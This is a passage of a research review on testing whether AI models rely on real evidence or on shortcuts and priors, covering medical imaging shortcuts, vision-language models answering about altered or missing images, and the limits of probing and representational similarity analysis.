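Testing a classifier on data where a cue is unrelated to the diagnosis can fail to reveal that the classifier relies on that cue. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. The AUC was 0.79 on both the standard test set and a balanced set, where sex carried no information. It fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on a set that reversed the link so that sex pointed to the wrong diagnosis 95% of the time.

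A network trained on rebalanced data scored 0.84 on the reversed set, so the set's difficulty alone does not explain the original network's drop. Testing only on the balanced set would have shown no drop. When the cue was an artificial trace of image processing in retinal scans, the AUC did fall from 0.99 without the trace to 0.92 on the balanced set, and it fell further to 0.74 on the reversed set.

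Finding that a model encodes which hospital an X-ray came from is not enough to predict how it will perform at other hospitals. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), training that made the hospital harder to identify from the model's activity improved accuracy at a new hospital in some cases but not in others.

Evaluators can at least start with cues that have misled medical models before. *RoentMod* lists side markers, the patient's age, sex and size, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. *SHORTKIT-ML* describes a case where scanner identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels. It also warns that a large pretrained model can pass a shortcut on to every task developers build on it.

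### Right outline, wrong animal

Segmentation models label every pixel of an image instead of giving one answer for the whole image. Developers usually score them by how well the predicted region overlaps the true one, but this score doesn't distinguish between missing part of an object and finding the object but naming it wrongly.

In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in identifying the type of bird from failures to find the bird, using a data set of land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. They trained one network on data where bird and background matched half the time and another on data where they matched 95% of the time, then tested both on equal numbers of all four combinations. The second network assigned 12.6% of bird pixels to the wrong type of bird, compared with 5.7% for the first. It mistook 4.0% of bird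 pixels for background, compared with 2.6%. The background therefore mostly affected which type of bird the network identified, rather than whether it found the bird. The test used only two types of bird, so it does not show how often this happens with many classes.

### Robots that follow the picture

Robots that take spoken or written instructions can follow a visual cue instead, whereas some models answer questions about an image from the wording alone. In one experiment in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, a simulated robot learned two tasks, each always filmed from its own camera angle. A conflict test then paired each task's instruction with the other task's camera angle.

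The model π0 completed 70% of its attempts when the instruction and camera angle were paired as in training. When they conflicted, it never succeeded, and in 99% of attempts it tried the task that matched the camera angle. A smaller model, SmolVLA, was trained on the same demonstrations and never followed the angle, so the data alone did not determine which cue a model would use. SmolVLA still completed only 10% of the tasks when the instruction and angle conflicted, but its failures had some other cause. An evaluator could only tell this by recording which task the robot attempted as well as whether it succeeded.

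## Testing whether a model uses the evidence it is given

An image classifier's shortcuts must rely on something in the picture. A model that is given a question along with the picture can also answer from what is usually true. If the question is how many legs the dog in a photograph has, the model can answer "four" without using the photograph and nearly always be right.

Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, can easily fall into this. Developers usually build them by connecting an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into internal activity, to a language model that has already learned a great deal about dogs. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how strongly training discourages such a model from ignoring the image. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest average loss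 for a model that ignores images is H(A | Q), the uncertainty about the answer that the question leaves. For a model that uses them it is H(A | Q, V). Ignoring images therefore costs

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose that 99% of the dogs in the training photographs have four visible legs, and that the photograph always settles the matter. Ignoring it then costs about 0.08 bits per question. If the question were whether the dog is awake, and half the dogs were, ignoring the photograph would cost a full bit, about twelve times as much. The same model may therefore learn to use the image for one question and not for the other.

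An evaluator can test whether a model relies on the image or on its expectations in two ways. The first is to alter the image so that it contradicts the expectation, for instance by giving a dog a fifth leg, and see which one the answer matches. This works like a conflict test on an image classifier, except that one of the competing cues is in the model's memory instead of the picture. The second is to remove the image and see whether the model still answers.

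### Dogs with five legs

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) on altered images. In one of its seven tasks, an image generator drew familiar animals and then added a leg to each. After rejecting unclear pictures, the researchers kept 91 animals (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five). They showed the models each animal at three sizes, for a total of 273 images, and asked how many legs it had.

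The five models gave the right number for the altered pictures 2.12% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 9.52% of the time, and none of the others reached 1%. All five had scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. This confirms that they had learned the subjects, but it doesn't show that they could count, because a model that always gives the usual number would also score 100%.

The other tasks used logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Across all seven tasks, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers matched the expected one. The 75.70% is a share of all answers, including some about unaltered illusions, where the expected answer is correct. Among the errors alone, close to nine in ten matched the expected answer.

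A model might also fail because it cannot detect the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the activity of image encoders, and it extracted the leg information with 95.26% accuracy. The internals of the five main models are not public, so this result must come from other models. A yes-or-no version of the questions gives better evidence about the main five. On questions such as whether a five-legged animal had four legs, they were correct only 25.11% of the time, whereas a model that couldn't make out the legs would be right about half the time.

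Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of expected answers to 35.12%. This suggests that a familiar scene helps to trigger the expectation, although an isolated object is also easier to examine. As models reasoned for longer, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% and then fell, but we can't tell whether the extra reasoning caused the fall or whether harder pictures prompted more reasoning. GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from summer 2025, made similar mistakes.

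This benchmark has two weaknesses. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the tasks may be hard for reasons unrelated to expectation. Image generators also tend to draw the familiar version of an object, so anyone who builds such a test needs to check every picture by hand. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings on its logo, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 generated counting images (36.4%) were good enough to use, compared with 120 of 135 images for identifying colours.

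### Where the count goes wrong

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a counting test that people find easy. It pairs each altered picture with its original, and most of the counts are small. People answered 98.9% of the questions correctly on the originals and 97.5% on the altered pictures. On the same 554 pairs, sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the altered pictures.

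The models included two commercial models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the original pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B had the highest score on the altered pictures, 64.6%.

The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. Each question had four options, so picking at random among the three wrong ones would give the usual count about a third of the time. Results were similar when the models had to write the number themselves.

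The rise from 2.12% in 2025 to 49.5% in 2026 can't be read as progress, because CounterCount offers a choice of answers and many of its alterations, such as a giraffe with five heads, are more conspicuous than one extra leg. The models gave the usual count in 64–67% of cases when the researchers removed parts, compared with 22–36% when they added parts. A test that only adds legs may therefore miss the more common failure.

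Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to find where the error arises. They first replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", and the results stayed almost the same. Recognising the subject in the picture is evidently enough to trigger the usual count. They conclude that the knowledge must come from the visual side of the model, but this does not follow, because the image encoder may only identify the animal as a parrot and the language model may supply the number of legs.

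They also measured attention, the set of weights that controls how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave the counted parts 35.2% more attention than when it answered wrongly. In Gemma-3-4B the difference was 19.6%. To check whether this mattered, the researchers amplified the attention to those parts, and they tried three other changes as well:

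| Change | Models tested | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that some pictures have unrealistic counts | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Allow reasoning before the answer | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Amplify attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

The last change adds no information to the picture, so the gain supports the view that models fail to use some of the evidence they already have. But all four gains are small compared with the 42-point gap between original and altered pictures, so most of that gap remains unexplained. The attention result is also a best case, because the researchers tried 12 settings on each model and kept the best one.

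### What makes the image win

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) investigated what determines whether a model follows its expectations or the image. Their main set consists of strange pictures, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They counted a picture for a given model only if the model gave the expected answer without the image, which ensures that there was an expectation to overcome. Across eleven open models, the answer matched the image in 64–82% of these conflicts, so expectation is weaker here than in the counting tasks.

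They described the results with the equation

log-odds that the image wins = a log τ − bπ + c,

where τ measures how clear the image is and π how strongly the model favours the expected answer without an image. Both weights, a and b, were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. In seven models where the researchers controlled the image size, the heaviest blur reduced the image's win rate by 20–48 points, whether the expectation was weak or strong. Yet clarity and expectation together explained only 3–10% of the variation between cases, so the equation describes a tendency and is little use for predicting a single answer.

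The object that contradicted the expectation was the part of the image that mattered most. Blurring only the eagle made the expected answer more likely, while removing the colour from an equally large area elsewhere had almost no effect. Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three commercial models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. These models gave the image's answer 83–91% of the time when shown only the part of the picture with the object in it, compared with 30–51% when shown a random part of the same size. Giving the expected answer is reasonable when the eagle isn't visible, so this is good evidence that the models use the relevant part of an image when they have it.

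In the open models, evidence from the object arrived between 53% and 74% of the way through the network at the position where the answer forms. A small group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions, then wrote it into the answer. Amplifying these heads corrected only 12–33% of the cases in which the model had followed expectation instead of the image. The models used the same route when image and expectation agreed, so there was no sign of a separate mechanism for conflicts.

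Many models shrink an image before processing it, which removes most of the blur applied to the full-size version. In the blurring experiments, clarity seemed to have no effect on three of the models until Vankadaru and DuTell applied the blur after the resizing.

### Answers about images that are not there

The second test removes the evidence. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) presented Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that the models are not given. The questions cover 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. On average, they confidently described the missing image in over 60% of cases. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image 90–100% of the time.

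The descriptions were sometimes very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number BYR 3342. When asked about the same absent tissue slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from absent medical images were skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a model like this may return a frightening diagnosis instead of an error message.

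The exact rate depends on the judge. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 to flag any reply that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. Ahmed and colleagues compared a similar judge with human readers, who agreed with fewer than half of its flags. But their test also included wrong images, and the judge flagged replies that described those images correctly. That error could not happen with Phantom-0, where there is no image to describe.

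It also matters how the evidence is missing, and an evaluator who tests only one kind of invalid image could badly misjudge a model. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models with blank and wrong images, using a stricter judge that knew what each model had been shown. The models answered as if the image were valid in 45.0–88.2% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 73.9% of blank images, 37.5% of wrong images of the right kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and 23.7% of unrelated images. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) adds images of pure noise to these types.

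Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to a gap in the training data. Ordinary data pair every question with a suitable image, so the loss does not depend on what the model does without one. After further training on valid pairs alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about 96.4% of invalid images, up from 44.7%. Adding blank and wrong images to the training data, with refusal as the correct response, reduced this to 6.1%, but the model then also refused 22.2% of the questions that had the right image.

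### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues next ran four 2025 models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images.

Part of the accuracy that remains without images comes from lucky guesses, because the researchers divided accuracy without images by accuracy with images and didn't correct for chance. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But with five options per question, random guessing would score 20%. Measured from that level, GPT-5.1 kept about 57% of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of vision. The correction matters more for yes-or-no questions, where a model that scored 80% with images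 would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned how the questions and their answers tend to go together, an advantage the radiologists did not have. Its score therefore shows that the benchmark is a poor measure of skill at reading X-rays.

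Benchmark designers often look for such giveaways by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses many of them. On all three benchmarks they tested, GPT-5.1 scored lower when instructed to guess than when given only the question, with no image. They suggest that the model has two modes and picks up the subtler patterns only in the one that assumes an image is present. The drop alone does not establish that these modes exist, because the instruction to guess also asked the model to explain its choice and may have made it more cautious.

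### The comparison that shows whether a model uses the image

A high score without images shows that many answers can be inferred from the questions alone, but not that a model ignores images when it has them. The 3-billion-parameter model was never given images, so its score can't show whether it would ignore them. GPT-5.1 scored almost 18 points higher on MicroVQA with images than without, so it must have used some of them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that restoring the images raised the accuracy of six open models by 16–45 points. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

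If the wording of 80 questions gives the answers away, a model that uses every image will get all 80 right, and may do so even when the images are removed. A model that never uses the images will also get all 80 right in both cases. To tell the two models apart, the evaluator has to keep each question and change its image so that the correct answer changes. The model that uses the images will then change its answers, while the other will repeat its old answers and get all 80 wrong.

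CounterCount's pairs are this kind of comparison. The models averaged 49.5% on altered pictures, where chance would give 25%, so they used the counted parts in some cases and not in others.

Swapping images at random is cheaper but harder to interpret. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked medical questions with the right image, a plain grey one and one from another question. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained further on medical text, and one trained further on medical questions with images. Both kinds of further training rewarded only correct answers. The table gives the results, in percent, on 100 questions from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD:

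| Version | Accuracy, right image | Accuracy, grey image | Accuracy, swapped image | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 44 | 45 | 43 |
| Trained on text | 63 | 51 | 49 | 42 |
| Trained with images | 63 | 44 | 46 | 29 |

The two trained versions are equally accurate with the right image, but they respond differently when it changes. Zafar and colleagues interpret the 29% as a collapse in the use of images, assuming that an unchanged answer means the model ignored the image. But the answer should stay the same if the question is whether a bone has a fracture and neither X-ray shows one. The version trained with images changed fewer answers after the swap but lost more accuracy, 17 points compared with 14, so its changes more often affected accuracy. With only 100 questions, these differences are uncertain.

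Another approach is to discard questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without it, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This score probably understates how well the model uses images, because the filter also removes questions that were answered correctly by luck and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer.

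### A probe for answers that would have been the same anyway

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (*Mirage Probes*, June 2026) looked for signs of this behaviour in the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Nobody can directly observe a model ignoring an image it was given, so they used a proxy, comparing each model's replies with and without the image. They labelled a reply given with the image as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it. If the model instead said that it needed an image, they labelled the reply given with the image as genuine use of it.

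They reworded each question four ways and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage and another did not, which gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question. On VQA-RAD, a simple probe of the models' main stream of activity identified the mirages with 75% accuracy in Ovis and 72% in Qwen, against 50% for chance. A classifier given only the text of the replies reached 62% and 59%, so the activity seems to contain information that the text does not.

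A second probe used the difference between a model's activity with and without the image, and reached 97.4% and 96.0%. These scores are less impressive because the researchers had defined a mirage by comparing the replies with and without the image, and this probe received the activity behind both replies.

The probes worked less well on two other benchmarks, whose questions contain more clues to the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that in one kind of mirage the model answers from the text alone, and in the other it forms an internal picture of something that isn't there. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is correlational. The mirage label is also open to the same objection as high scores without images. A model may read pneumonia correctly from an X-ray and also guess pneumonia when the X-ray is missing. Its two replies would match, so the probe would learn to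 classify the first as a mirage.

### Questions with the right grammar and the wrong meaning

A text-only model can also respond to something other than the evidence it is given. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question is nonsense, but its words follow the same sequence of adverb, verb and name.

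To study this under control, they trained OLMo 2 models on sentences that linked pairs of names, such as a city and its country. Each type of relation had its own grammatical pattern. They then altered the evidence by changing the words while keeping the pattern, or by expressing the relation in a pattern that belonged to another type. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter version still completed the pair, in percent:

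| Wording | Relation's own pattern | Another relation's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same grammatical types | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84 | 50 |

Reversing the meaning made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. A model that had memorised the pairs would also pass that test, but this model lost more than half its accuracy when the pattern changed, which would not happen with memorisation alone. The Paris example is extreme, since the results for random words show that grammar alone was rarely enough. The model usually also needed words that made some kind of sense.

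The evidence from widely used models is weaker. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 69% at judging the sentiment of short posts when the reworded prompts had familiar patterns and 36% when they had unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues didn't know which patterns were in GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered the original prompt correctly and as unfamiliar if it did not. A model that fails on a prompt will often fail on a reworded version of it, whether or not the pattern is familiar. They also tested no reasoning models, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

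## Reading internal activations without being misled

Swapping images or rewording questions can show which evidence a model's answers depend on, but not what happens between the input and the answer. If a model misjudges a traffic light, for example, an evaluator has to examine its internal activity to find out whether it ever encoded the colour. The usual methods measure how clearly or strongly a feature appears in that activity, which can differ greatly from how much the model's computation depends on the feature.

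### What the usual methods measure

Suppose that each input has two features, e and h, each independently +1 or −1, and that a network has to report both. Its last hidden layer has two units, with activities 3e and h. The output layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 3, so the network reports both features equally strongly. Four common methods give different impressions of this network.

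A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from another model's activity. The usual kind is linear. It computes w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the list of unit activities for input x, and uses the sign as its answer. A linear probe would recover both e and h perfectly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high accuracy shows that the information is present. Low accuracy may mean that it is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Neither result shows whether the model uses the information.

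A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang trained the same probe on a control task that it could solve only by memorising (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). If selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

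Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often plot only the first two or three directions. In the example, the first component is e, so keeping only that component would lose h.

To measure variance explained, researchers reverse the probe and predict the activity from the feature:

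R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²,

where f(x) is the feature's value, W is the best linear rule for predicting activity from it, E is the average over inputs, and each unit's activity is measured from its mean. The two units have variances of 9 and 1, so e explains 90% of the total and h explains 10%.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by listing the distances between each system's activity patterns for every pair of inputs, then correlating the two lists. This works even if the systems have different numbers of units. In the example, the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if they differ only in e, 4 if they differ only in h, and 40 if they differ in both. These distances correlate at 0.99 with those of a network that represents only e, and at −0.41 with those of one that represents only h. If e and h had equal variance, both correlations would be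 0.5.

PCA, variance explained and RSA all treat variance as a sign of importance, but variance doesn't indicate importance in this network because the output layer cancels the difference in scale.

### Two features, both learned perfectly

Ordinary training produces networks like this. In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the number of 1s among four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. Each network had a separate output for each feature and learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

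The figures given earlier, over 50% of the variance for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one, come from the layer just before the outputs, where the remaining computation is the same for both features. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard one.

A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that matched the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components.

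The weak signal still controlled the network's answers. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's typical activity on inputs with the feature and on inputs without it. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test input. The answer about the other feature changed only when they used an extremely large multiple of the hard feature's difference. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change in activity than reversing the answer about the easy one, as we would expect if the hard feature takes up less of the activity.

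### Why the easy feature takes up more of the activity

One cause is that networks usually learn the simpler feature first. To test this, the researchers trained networks on the hard feature alone until the networks had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. Take XOR, which is 1 here when the two inputs differ. One network might use a unit for "at least one is on" and a unit for "both are on", then subtract. Another might use a unit for "only X" and a unit for "only Y", then add:

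| X, Y | XOR | "At least one", "both" | "Only X", "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The "at least one" network gives the middle two rows the same activity, and the "only" network gives the top and bottom rows the same activity. Each loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no formula can convert either representation into the other. If the four rows are equally common, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in either pair of units, even though those units only compute XOR. By contrast, an input's value explains all the variance in a unit that copies it.

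To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activity from all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs instead of from the hard feature's value alone, which captures any way of combining those inputs. When the networks had learned both features together, a large gap between the features remained. When they had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases it reversed slightly in favor of the hard feature. An evaluator can rarely repeat this analysis on a large model, because it requires knowing in advance which inputs matter.

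A feature's frequency in the training data also affects how much variance it explains. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the networks learned both perfectly.

### Transformers and image networks

Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, but the most strongly represented feature varied with the layer. In one task, models read a string of letters and reported eight of its features in sequence. Just before the output, simpler features usually explained more variance, as did features the model had to report earlier. With strings of nested brackets, activity just before the output mostly reflected the type of the first bracket, while activity in the encoder, which processes the input, mostly reflected nesting depth. A claim about which feature a model represents most strongly may therefore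 be true of only one layer.

The number of possible answers also affected how much variance a feature explained. In sentences from an artificial English grammar, a noun's identity explained much more of the variance in activations near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural.

The simplest feature was not always the one that image networks represented most strongly. The researchers trained two kinds of convolutional network to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Plain networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have connections that skip some layers, represented shape most strongly, although they also learned colour fastest. When the pictures contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, both kinds represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. These were all small models trained on synthetic data, so the results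 are a reason to measure the bias in a given model rather than assume its direction.

The bias can also influence what a model learns next. The researchers trained new classifiers on a network's activity, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Retraining only a model's last layer could produce the same preference.

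### Networks that look alike but compute different things

Comparing activations can overstate or understate how similar two networks' computations are. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature with networks that computed only one of them. The network that computed both looked very similar to the easy-only network and very different from the hard-only one. Even hard-only networks that differed only in their training run did not look particularly similar to each other.

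In some cases, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs more than they resembled each other. A similarity score, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether two models compute the same things.

### Whether capable models converge

The Platonic representation hypothesis, that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, rests largely on comparisons of this kind. Besides their measurements on language and vision models, Huh and colleagues offer a theoretical argument. They imagine a world in which every picture and every text fully determines the event that produced it. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together from those that don't, then gives observations a and b a similarity of

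log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

plus a constant. This is a measure of how much more often a occurs near b than it does in general. Since these frequencies are properties of the events, a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only text should end up with the same similarities. As an illustration, Huh and colleagues worked out which colours are similar from how often they occur together, once in photographs and once in text. Both gave roughly the layout that human colour perception does.

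Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if pictures and text contain different information. They found that more detailed captions made the representations of vision and language models more similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that this improvement stops at captions of about 100–250 words, when the representations are still much less similar than those of two vision models or two language models.

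Koepke and colleagues mainly criticise the size of the original test, which used 1,024 captioned pictures. Each picture's ten nearest neighbours made up about 1% of the set, so two models could agree on a neighbour because both recognised a car and the set had few other cars. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two models of the same kind held up far better. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable only if the neighbourhood grew with the set to cover the nearest 1%. The models agree on broad categories but order the items within them differently.

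The trend towards greater agreement may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the rise Huh and colleagues reported did not continue in recent models when they were judged by their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when models were judged by two older tests of language prediction and common sense.

In another critique, Gröger and colleagues concluded that language and vision models converge only in local relationships. They measured the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models. After they corrected for chance similarity, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole pattern of activity, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether the models place the same inputs close together.

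*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links. More capable models shared more of these links, which suggests that their agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but they agreed much less on the links' lengths.

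Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. About 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of the evidence from links repeats the evidence from neighbours. They also show that the global trend can disappear because researchers apply the correction to the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers, prepared as in the original study, the global measure still rose with the size of the language model. They consider global convergence an open question.

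### A proof of convergence and its limits

The latest defence is a mathematical proof by Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. It covers models that learn from pairs of related inputs. Training makes the representations within a pair similar, while a further rule keeps different inputs from all getting the same representation. The proof shows that models trained separately on pictures and on text will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if every input determines the state of the world, both models' pairs link states in the same way, and the best representation is unique up to a rotation.

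In their experiments, the choice of pairs mattered a great deal. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of texts about the same scene, reached an overlap of 0.184 with a vision model, compared with 0.154 for the best language model they tested, which had 72 billion parameters. On the same collection of text, training on such pairs needed 42 times fewer samples than next-word prediction to reach the same overlap. This is strong evidence that agreement depends on the training task as well as on scale.

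The theorem itself is harder to apply. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out a problem if both inputs in every pair show exactly the same state. Suppose the world has three equally common states, and each model represents a state by one number, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the states:

| | Cow | Camel | Dog |
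|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Both models represent the two inputs in every pair identically, so both satisfy this training objective perfectly. Yet their numbers are uncorrelated, and model 2 does not distinguish cows from camels. Pairs that link different but related states can avoid this problem. But captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the experiments don't meet the theorem's condition that every input determines the state. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that better pairs improve agreement, but not as evidence of convergence up to a rotation.

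### What convergence would say about one particular model

The evidence supports convergence between capable models' representations only for broad categories. An evaluator who understood how one model represents these categories could apply that knowledge to the next, but would still need to check finer distinctions, such as the differences between two breeds of cow, in each model.

The agreement may also be less informative than it looks. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) suggest that different systems may mainly share the easiest features, which dominate activity in all of them. They also raise the possibility that efficient computation and learning push systems towards similar solutions. One result from Koepke and colleagues fits the first explanation. Agreement between vision and language models peaked at 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest directions of activity, and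 fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. But they did not test whether those three directions carry the easiest features.

A representation found in only one system may not be a fault. Balestriero and LeCun give the example of a camera's viewpoint. Captions don't specify it, but a model that acts through the camera has to track it. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly studied whether representations converge in models that predict the results of actions, where such details matter most.

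### Whether "bias" is the right word

In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues question their own use of the word "bias". A network has to compute easy and hard features differently, so a difference in activity may simply reflect that difference in computation. The difference in activity also has real effects, such as on how large a push is needed to change an answer. They keep the word because the difference biases the conclusions people draw from common analyses. In this sense, "bias" describes a risk for the evaluator more than a defect in the network, which outputs the hard feature perfectly even though that feature accounts for only 5% of the variance.

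They use homomorphic encryption to show how far activity and computation could come apart. This is a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple version works for XOR. Take two secret bits, x and y, and hide each by XORing it with its own random key bit, j for x and k for y. The XOR of the two hidden bits is then

(x XOR j) XOR (y XOR k) = (x XOR y) XOR (j XOR k).

Anyone who has the keys can recover x XOR y from this, but to anyone else every bit in the calculation looks random. A probe without the keys would do no better than chance, even though the system computes the right answer at every step. More advanced schemes can run any algebraic calculation this way.

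The encryption example proves that a failed probe cannot establish that a model lacks a piece of information. Nobody suggests that trained networks encrypt their activity, though, and these encryption schemes are generally too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues think that practical limits of this kind may push learning systems towards simpler formats.

### Decode, intervene, check and repeat

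A successful probe needs a further test to check whether the model uses the information the probe found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activity at the objects' positions, but replacing that activity did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing it changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

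An evaluator who wants to know whether a model uses a feature can proceed as follows:

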